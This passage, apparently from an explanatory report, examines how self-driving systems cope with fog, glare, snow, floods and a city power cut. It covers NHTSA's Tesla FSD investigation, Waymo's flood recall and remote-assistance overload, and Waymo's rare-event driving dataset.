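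Researchers could separate the two explanations for Indian roads by giving a planner perfect object labels and testing it in a simulator whose road users react as Indian drivers do. If a planner trained on foreign roads struggled there but did well after training on local drives, the problem would be missing data. If it still froze or forced its way through after that training, it would need a different design. The test would also be fair for any company that says its software works across countries, provided the company reports collisions and progress together.

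## Fog, rain, snow and glare: what happens to the sensors and the networks

Fog can hide a pedestrian completely, and the software may not detect that anything is missing. Fortune (2024) reported that a Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023. The car had entered an area of reduced visibility with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance software, switched on.

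### The investigation of Tesla's software

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after finding four FSD crashes in reduced roadway visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of these conditions. Two of the crashes, in Nipton, California, and Red Mills, Virginia, involved other passenger cars, according to Notebookcheck.

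By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on the software's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. Tesla added the system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar to rely on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

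Tesla began developing an update to this system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The count also can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog, dust or glare.

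On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, listed in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight from 12 August to 23 September. The investigation was still running in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). As of early December there was no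 public sign of a recall or a decision to close the investigation.

### How early a warning has to come

A car at 65 mph travels 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 2 seconds to respond to a warning and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car covers 58 metres before braking and 60 metres while braking, so the warning has to come about 118 metres, or 4 seconds, before the hazard. In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, even a driver who is watching the road can't make up for a late warning at that speed.

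The driver also has to notice the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on safety, but Tesla's reasons aren't public.

False alarms could be one reason to soften an alert. Suppose visibility is poor during 1% of driving minutes, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 2% of the clear ones. Over 10,000 minutes it raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two in three are false. Drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. If engineers raise the threshold to cut false alerts, the detector will miss more real fog or report it later. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the actual counts of correct and false detections, and for the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust.

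Detecting poor visibility is difficult because an empty road in fog and a road with a stopped car hidden in the fog can produce almost the same image. The software can use indirect evidence, such as a patch of overexposed pixels or lane lines that fade much closer to the car than usual, but lines may also fade because the paint is worn.

Drivers' expectations matter as well, because a driver who believes FSD can handle fog has little reason to take over when fog appears. In its letter, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

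### What fog does to a camera and a lidar

Fog scatters light. Some of the light from a pedestrian never reaches the camera, and light from elsewhere scatters into the camera and brightens the whole scene. The contrast that remains at distance d is

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures how quickly the fog removes light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, β is about 3/V.

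With a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps e^(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so its echo has e^(−3), or about 5%, of its strength in clear air. Lidar's infrared wavelengths are much smaller than a typical fog droplet, so fog weakens them about as much as it weakens visible light.

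An echo also weakens with distance when there is no fog, roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark object at 200 metres in clear air. In fog its range is the distance R at which

R · e^(βR) = 200

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Range of the 200 m lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 47% | 22% | 70 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 48 m |
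| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% | 31 m |

These percentages don't mean a camera works better than a lidar in fog. A lidar supplies its own light and can detect very faint echoes, while a camera may fail to distinguish a grey coat from grey fog even with 22% of the contrast left. But fog droplets near the lidar also send back light, which the software can mistake for an object. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so the software can ignore a weak early echo if a stronger one follows from a solid surface.

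Jalopnik's description of Tesla's cameras as "essentially blind" in such conditions is true of dense fog or a low sun directly ahead, but in moderate fog a car can still drive safely if it slows down. If it detects an obstacle 48 metres away and starts braking half a second later, it can stop in time from about 51 mph on a dry road, or from about 40 mph on a slippery road where it can brake at only 4 m/s².

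### Glare and counting photons

Glare adds stray light to the image, which lowers contrast, as described for lane markings. In April 2025 Tesla said it had eliminated the performance loss from glare with a method it calls "direct photon-counting", but it hasn't published how the method works. The name suggests that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture, which can lose detail in very bright and very dark areas.

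Raw readings could help a lot, but they can't remove all the effects of glare. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly, typically by about √N around an average of N. Suppose a pedestrian changes a pixel's count by 100 against a background of 1,000. The random variation is about 32, so the change is about three times as large and can be seen. If glare adds 99,000 photons, the variation rises to about 316, and the same change of 100 is too small to distinguish from it.

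Averaging 100 neighbouring pixels would restore the factor of three. That works for a nearby person who covers hundreds of pixels but not for a distant one who covers ten. It also fails if the light saturates the pixels, because they then all give the same maximum reading. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify which cars have photon counting and to provide all its tests of the method in reduced visibility.

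### What radar keeps and what it lacks

Car radars commonly use radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so in fog the echo from an object 50 metres away keeps almost all its strength. Heavy rain weakens the echo more because raindrops are closer in size to the waves, but at that distance it still keeps roughly 80% of its strength. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the object's approach speed.

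Radar's picture is coarse because the smallest angle it can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.04 radians, which covers 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A pedestrian standing beside a parked car may therefore appear with it as a single object. Radars with more antennas can separate smaller angles, but none can detect painted lines or what is printed on a sign.

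Radar measures speed only along the line between the sensor and the object. A person walking straight across the car's path has almost no speed along that line, so she can look like a stationary object. Roads are full of stationary objects that reflect radio waves, including signs, bridges and manhole covers, and a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable. Engineers often program the software to give stationary echoes less weight unless another sensor confirms them, but in fog the other sensors may not be able to confirm them.

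### Wet lenses, false points and hidden lanes

A raindrop on a camera's cover acts as a small lens that distorts and blurs the view. Dirt and ice can block it completely. A wiper can clear a camera behind the windscreen, but cameras mounted elsewhere need another way to stay clean. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automated system with heating elements that keeps the vehicle's sensors clear. Radar needs protection too, because wet snow packed over the antenna can block much of the signal.

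Falling snow creates false lidar points when flakes near the car reflect the laser. Software can remove many of them by deleting points that have few neighbours, since a flake usually produces one or two points and a car produces hundreds. The software has to search a wider area for neighbours at greater distances because the laser beams spread apart. If adjacent beams are 0.2° apart, their points on a wall are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres but 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. A filter that looks for neighbours within 10 centimetres would work at 10 metres, but at 100 metres it would delete much of the wall, or a pedestrian.

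The software can also wait to see whether a point persists, because a snowflake moves on and a person usually stays nearby. At ten scans a second, waiting for two more scans takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost 3 metres.

Snow on the ground hides lane lines and kerbs. A detailed map still shows where they are, but it can be a poor guide to where traffic should go, because ploughs leave banks that narrow the street and drivers follow tyre tracks that may straddle two painted lanes. A car that kept exactly to its mapped lane could end up beside a driver following the tracks.

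Snow and ice lengthen stopping distances, and better sensors can't change that. From 25 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. On packed snow, where braking may reach only 2 m/s², it needs 31 metres, and on ice at 1 m/s² it needs 62 metres. The car therefore has to estimate the grip before it needs to brake hard.

### A clear-weather network meets fog

Even when an object remains visible, a network trained in clear weather may fail to recognise it. A common model of fog changes the brightness x of each pixel to

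x′ = t · x + (1 − t) · A, with t = e^(−βd)

A is the brightness of the fog. Suppose a dark coat with brightness 50 is in front of a road with brightness 150, both 50 metres away, in fog with brightness 200 and t at 22%. The coat's brightness becomes 167 and the road's becomes 189. The difference between them has shrunk from 100 to 22, and both are now close to the brightness of the fog.

Because t depends on distance, the same image can contain a normal-looking car at 5 metres and a pale, indistinct one at 60. Making the whole image darker or sharper can't correct both. Software given every distance could reverse the formula, but dividing by t would also multiply the camera's random noise, by 4.5 in this example.

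Snow gives the pavement and the road the same colour and texture, and a wet road reflects headlights upside down, which can look like extra vehicles. Adding labelled examples to address these problems is slow, and in dense fog annotators may not be able to see the objects they need to label.

Christos Sakaridis and colleagues at ETH Zurich addressed that problem with ACDC, the bad-weather dataset mentioned in the comparison with Indian roads. Published in 2021, it has 4,006 images divided almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. Each comes with a picture of roughly the same place in clear daytime conditions, which helped annotators identify what the bad-weather image showed. The annotators also marked regions they still couldn't label with certainty, so researchers can test whether a network detects which parts of an image are unclear. Tesla's degradation detection system has to do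 something similar.

### Learning from bad weather without labels

Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from another. In simplified form, it minimises

error on labelled clear images + λ · penalty on unlabelled bad-weather images

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Methods differ mainly in the penalty. These are mIoU scores on ACDC for networks that had labels only for Cityscapes:

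| Method | How it uses the bad-weather images | Score on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Ignores them | 38.0% |
| ADVENT (2019) | Pushes predictions on both sets of images to look statistically alike | 32.7% |
| FDA (2020) | Gives clear images the colours and lighting of bad-weather ones | 45.7% |
| DAFormer (2022) | Trains on labels that the network itself predicts | 55.4% |
| HRDA (2022) | Adds high-resolution detail to DAFormer | 68.0% |
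| MIC (2023) | Hides patches of the image, so the network must use the surroundings | 70.4% |

ADVENT did worse than no adaptation. Matching the overall statistics doesn't ensure that the right categories match, and a network could reduce the penalty by treating snowy pavement like road. The last three methods use a newer network than the first three, so the jump from 45.7% to 55.4% is partly due to the better network. The further 15-point gain from DAFormer to MIC came on the same kind of network.

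A network that trains on its own predicted labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it confidently labels a snowbank as a wall, training on that label will make it more confident. DAFormer reduces this risk by taking the labels from a slowly changing average of the network's recent versions and giving them less weight when few were predicted with high confidence. This works better for random mistakes than for consistent ones.

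Synthetic weather avoids this danger, because the clear image's labels still apply after someone adds fog with the formula above. FDA, a simple relative of this approach, gained almost 8 points. But the formula assumes even fog and needs the distance of every pixel. It also leaves out the glow around headlights, drops on the lens and changes in how people drive when they can't see far. Labels also remain on objects that the synthetic fog has completely hidden, and training on those labels teaches the network to guess.

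These benchmark scores date from 2023 at the latest, and newer networks trained first on much larger image collections probably do better. Companies are also using more training data. Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early users in November 2026 with a vision network trained on millions of internet videos, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather, but the notes include no test conditions or separate results for fog or glare. According to the notes, Tesla also made its monitoring of drivers' attention less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, where a late warning leaves the least room to brake.

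### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's first argument for cameras is that engineers designed roads for human eyes. Musk has dismissed lidar as unnecessary (Newsday, 2026) and argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras don't, the software has to choose between them, and either choice may be wrong. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can put them on millions of cars and learn from what they record. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

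Waymo argues that cameras, radar and lidar complement each other, especially in bad weather. Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera misses 1% of hazards in clear weather and a radar misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.1% of the time. In fog the camera may miss 60% while the radar still misses 10%, so both miss the same hazard 6% of the time. Adding a lidar in fog helps less than its clear-weather record suggests, because fog degrades both the lidar and the camera.

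Musk's objection about disagreement points to a real engineering problem. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will brake for the false alarms of both, but waiting for them to agree loses the radar's advantage in fog. Weighting each sensor by its likely error, as in the lane example, works only if the car can detect that the camera has become less reliable. A second kind of sensor helps with this, because a radar still tracking a vehicle that the cameras have lost is good evidence of a problem with the cameras. A car with only cameras has to detect the problem from the poor images themselves.

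People drive in fog by sight, and careful drivers slow down. A camera-only car that recognised fog early and slowed enough could be as safe as those drivers. But human drivers also crash in fog and glare, so matching them is a modest target. Fleet data can teach a network to recognise faint shapes, but not to detect a pedestrian completely hidden by fog.

The argument about cost is getting weaker. In *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), Telemetry analyst Sam Abuelsamid says Waymo's sixth-generation system costs about half as much as the fifth. He estimates the price of a complete vehicle at $60,000 to $70,000, compared with $140,000 to $150,000 for the older Jaguar, though part of that saving comes from a cheaper car.

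The nine crashes NHTSA is examining can't settle the dispute, because there is no comparison with similar cars that used radar on the same roads. The agency has asked Tesla for any validation work in reduced visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone, which would be closer to a direct test. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title proves little without the document, which isn't public.

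### Driverless cars in winter

Waymo says it has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and reduces the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car shares the conditions it detects with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo also practises skids on closed courses and simulates rare events, such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans.

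The programme addresses most of the problems that snow causes, but the description is Waymo's own and includes no test results. Waymo also says it drew on more than 100 million driverless miles to develop the sixth-generation system. The tens of thousands of snowy miles are at most about 0.1% of that, so on most of those miles the car never had to find a lane under snow.

Independent evidence is only starting to arrive. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it began driverless testing in Detroit, with passenger rides limited to employees at first. Denver officials told a council committee in November that Waymo had 60 vehicles there, covering 50 square miles. Police had responded to four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault,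 according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, which doesn't mention snow.

One winter in Denver won't show precisely how safe the cars are in snow either. If each of the 60 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 90,000 miles in ten snowy days, and human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes that injure someone. Waymo also sets rules for the weather its cars can operate in, city by city. If it keeps them parked during the worst storms, passengers will be safer, but researchers will learn little from the crash record about how the cars handle those storms. They would need the miles driven on snow and ice, the hours when weather stopped service, and the number of times cars needed help from remote staff.

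## Flooded streets and a power cut: conditions that reach a whole fleet at once

Parking robotaxis during a storm protects people only if the company does it in time. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car that was still driving in San Antonio, Texas, entered a flooded road and the current carried it away. That day, 4.42 inches (11 cm) of rain fell at the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). It took days to recover the car from Salado Creek (Pope and Salazar, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles after car drives into*, 2026).

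A flood or a power cut can affect hundreds of robotaxis in the same hour. Because the cars run similar software, one weakness in it can leave cars blocking many streets at once.

### The robotaxi that slowed and drove in

The road in San Antonio had a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and the car "proceeded at reduced speed". The software detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

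Waymo said that, because of the defect, its cars tended to slow but not stop for flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. It gave no cause in the filing. Stopping in a 40 mph lane risks a crash from behind, so engineers may have made the software less likely to stop there. SFist guessed that Waymo had overcorrected after its cars had earlier stopped at small puddles. Waymo has confirmed neither explanation.

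A lower speed might have spared the girl in Santa Monica, and it helps a car keep its grip on a thin film of water, but it doesn't stop a car from floating in deep water. A 2,300 kg electric car measuring 4.7 by 1.9 metres displaces about 890 kg of water for every 10 centimetres the water rises above its floor. If no water leaked in, the car would float once the water was about 26 centimetres above the floor. At half that height, the tyres carry only half the car's weight, so a current can push it sideways more easily.

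### Operating limits as a remedy

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

These limits were an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. No such report had appeared in press coverage by late November, so the final remedy may still be unfinished. Waymo did file a description of new software for the freeway recall in June.

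A company can apply an operating limit within hours, without making the car better at judging the depth of water. But the company then has to predict which roads will flood, and it can be wrong.

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio accident, several inches of rain fell on Atlanta. According to EVwire, Waymo said that an empty car there had "encountered a flooded road and stopped". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes videos of a Waymo on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Either that car stopped too late or the water rose around it. Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, recorded her ride in a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded.

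The April restrictions were for higher-speed roads, so they may never have applied to these Atlanta streets, whose speed limit is not in the reports. If they didn't apply, they left a gap, as did Waymo's first school-bus repair, which covered only some of the ways its cars could pass a bus illegally.

Waymo paused service in Atlanta, and in Texas because of forecast storms, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas ahead of potentially* (2026). The pauses soon covered six cities: Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

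### Why depth is hard to judge

A puddle one centimetre deep and a flood one metre deep can look the same on the surface. Water reflects only about 2% of the light that hits it from directly above. But a camera 2 metres above the road views water 20 metres ahead at an angle of less than 6° to the surface, where the water reflects more than half the light, so the camera mostly records the sky and nearby buildings. Mud hides much of what the camera could otherwise see below the surface.

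Lidar has a similar problem. Most of a pulse that hits smooth water at a shallow angle bounces away from the car, leaving a gap in the point cloud. A film of water on the road can leave the same gap. If the reflected pulse hits a wall and returns by the same route, the software may calculate a false point below the road.

The car can get better evidence from the surroundings. Still water is level, so a car with a precise map of the road's height can calculate

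depth at a point = height of the water's edge − height of the road at that point

If a road falls at a 4% slope towards an underpass and the water begins 10 metres before the lowest point, the water is 40 centimetres deep at that point. An error of one metre in locating the water's edge changes the estimated depth by only 4 centimetres. This calculation is less reliable for flowing water, whose surface may slope, and fails if the flood has washed away the road since the survey. AccuWeather warns that water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles and fast currents.

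A car can also judge floodwater without a height map. A kerb is often about 15 centimetres high, so if water covers it, the water beside it is probably at least that deep. The software can check how far the water reaches up the wheels of a passing car. Drifting branches suggest a current. Rain gauges, flood alerts and records of where water has collected can warn the car before it arrives, and a robotaxi that finds deep water can warn the others.

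A neural network could learn to combine these clues, but it would need examples with known depths. Even a recording of a car crossing a flood safely shows only that the water was shallow enough for that car.

### When a car should stop for water

In early May a Waymo appeared to make the opposite mistake in Austin when it blocked North Lamar, a main road, because of water on the surface. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. That doesn't prove the robotaxi could have crossed, because the water may have been deeper in its lane. Roads usually slope towards the kerb to drain, and a 2% slope makes the water about 7 centimetres deeper one lane closer to the kerb.

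A simple rule can balance the two errors. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C_flood the cost of driving into deep water, and C_stop the cost of stopping for shallow water. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_flood, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_flood)

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the estimated chance that the water is too deep to cross is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

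This produces many needless stops when shallow puddles are common. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 patches of water in a storm and only 10 are too deep. The software warns at 95% of the deep patches and 5% of the shallow ones, which gives about 9.5 correct warnings and 500 false ones. The probability of deep water after a warning is then 9.5 / 509, or 1.9%. That is above the threshold, so the cars stop about 509 times, and 98% of the stops are needless.

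The stops are still worthwhile if every needless stop does the same harm, because the 500 needless ones do 500 units of harm, while avoiding 9.5 floods prevents about 940. But a robotaxi that blocks the only passable lane can hold up a whole street, including other robotaxis and ambulances. If a needless stop does ten times as much harm in these conditions, the threshold for stopping rises to 10 / (10 + 99), or 9.2%. The cars should then drive on after a warning that has only a 1.9% chance of being right, and one car would be flooded in each of the ten deep patches.

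Neither result is acceptable, but better depth estimates can reduce both kinds of error. If the software gave false warnings at 0.5% of shallow patches instead of 5%, there would be about 50 needless stops, and a warning would mean a 16% chance of deep water. The cars should then stop under either assumption about harm. Engineers can also make each stop less disruptive by having the car turn round or pull into a side street before it reaches the water.

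### Stuck cars in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, almost as much as the city normally gets in all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of its cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five still got stuck on flooded streets.

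One of them stopped at Oak and Cole streets in the lane with the least water and blocked it. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another as disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) calls the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. A disabled car may have driven in too far, while an "unwilling" one may have stopped needlessly. The published accounts don't show which error was more common.

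Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. that day, after cars had become stuck. For the next storm it acted earlier, stopping service at 4 a.m. on 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that the company cited the forecast, unusually high tides and official advice to avoid unnecessary travel. Pausing early is safer, but passengers across the region lose service even if only a few streets flood.

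Amy Gutiérrez was a passenger in a Waymo car that stopped at a flooded junction on 18 November. She said Waymo's staff tried and failed for half an hour before they manoeuvred it remotely into the right-hand lane. In February Waymo had told Congress that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but that they had never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Staff may have used that function for Gutiérrez's car, or they may have suggested a route that the car then drove itself.

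### What remote assistance does

Waymo's remote assistance staff don't watch each car continuously. The software requests their advice and can accept or reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad, so the connection itself is fast. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

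One agent for every 43 cars is enough if the cars rarely need help and need it at different times, but on 20 December 2025 many of them needed help at once.

### Dark traffic lights and a growing queue

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

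Waymo (2026), in a response to the California Public Utilities Commission, gave this sequence of events:

| Time on 20 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
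| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and tries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, so the number overstates the problem at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo initially withheld the count as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

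The remaining stops still had serious effects. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. It says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

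### Why help for rare events ran out

Companies can plan remote assistance efficiently when requests are independent. Take a fleet of 3,000 cars that each ask one question an hour, with each answer taking an agent one minute. These rates are invented, but they show how the problem arises. On average, 50 cars need an agent in any given minute. The typical variation around that average is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

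N is the number of cars, p is the chance that a given car needs help in that minute (here 1/60), and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' needs for help. If the cars are independent, ρ is zero and the variation is about 7. Seventy agents would then be sufficient over 99% of the time.

Raising ρ to just 0.01 increases the standard deviation to 39 requests. The average is still 50, but one standard deviation above it is now 89, far more than 70 agents can handle. Insurers have the same problem with floods, because thousands of customers may claim on the same day.

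The queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. If dark traffic signals raise requests from the usual 50 a minute to 80, the agents can answer only 70 of them. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an agent. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but they also block other cars.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require answering one particular car's request first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. Writing before Waymo published its explanation, he suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a shortage of staff alone would.

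Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The cars' performance in the first hours supports him. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software also contributed, because it kept requesting confirmation when responses had become slow. A check that takes a few seconds may be worthwhile, but it can do more harm than good when it leaves a car in a junction for several minutes.

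Smith also questions whether such a car is fully driverless. He argues that Level 3 may describe it better than Level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane until someone helps, in a way a human driver would not.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can now mark a whole region as without power. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

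In the invented example, halving the extra questions would cut the total to 65 a minute, which 70 agents could handle. This is better than hiring enough people for the worst possible day. Waymo also said it had improved training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. Its representatives wouldn't tell the city how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity for emergencies.

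Regional instructions suit a power cut because the right response is similar at every dark signal. A flood is harder because one street may be passable while the next is not, so the same instruction won't suit every car. Waymo can close the whole area to its cars, but those already there still need to find a dry way out.

Smith notes that if a power cut disabled the wireless networks, the cars could receive no remote help. They would also miss any new instructions about the region and would have to get out of traffic using only the software and maps already on board.

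## Training on rare events: the Waymo end-to-end dataset and driving models that reason

Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic lights after the San Francisco power cut, and most of the other fixes described so far also followed a failure. Some engineers think this pattern can end, because they expect a large enough network, trained on enough unusual events, to cope with events that were not in its training data.

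### The case for more data and larger models

A large enough fleet can encounter even very rare events fairly quickly. At the mileage Tesla claims for its fleet, an event that happens once in a billion miles would occur about every five days. Koopman gives a less favourable example, in which each kind of surprise occurs on average once every 100 billion miles. Tesla's fleet would drive that far in 16 months and, if the surprises came at random, would encounter about 63% of the kinds at least once.

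The network may not need training examples of every rare event. A ladder, a mattress and a roll of carpet in a freeway lane require similar responses, so a network trained on two of them may handle the third. Pretraining on internet images also exposes a network to most things that could fall off a truck.

But before the software can learn from an event that a car drives past, someone has to find the few seconds that matter among hours of ordinary driving and decide what the right response was. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did both for its Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a set of 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each.

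### How Waymo found the rare clips

The clips include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph, according to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page. Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, movements and map features in the company's driving logs. Xu and colleagues wrote rules to search those labels for situations such as road closures, aggressive cut-ins and animals on the road, and sorted the results into 11 categories.

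In one batch of 6,391,012 miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the batch, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page gives 0.003%, which is ten times too small based on these figures.

The rules can find an event only if the labelling software registered something unusual, so they could miss an event if the software overlooked an object or mistook it for something ordinary. For the Spotlight category, researchers partly avoided this problem by using Gemini, Google's model for text and images, to search the logs for particular strange objects, and then picking challenging scenes by hand. But someone still had to think of the objects to search for. The dataset is therefore a sample of rare events that Waymo's staff and software could already recognise as rare.

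### Why raters replaced the recorded path

Researchers often score a planner by how far its planned path is from the path the recorded car took. Suppose a ladder falls off a truck and the recorded driver steers around it, though braking would have been just as safe. A planner that brakes would be tens of metres from the recorded car's position after five seconds and would get a poor score.

Xu and colleagues instead asked trained raters to judge several paths. For each clip, the raters chose the moment when the event called for a decision. A forecasting network proposed up to 64 paths, and the raters picked three from a shortlist and scored them from 0 to 10. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions for combined faults.

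A new planner's path takes its score from a nearby rated path:

score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

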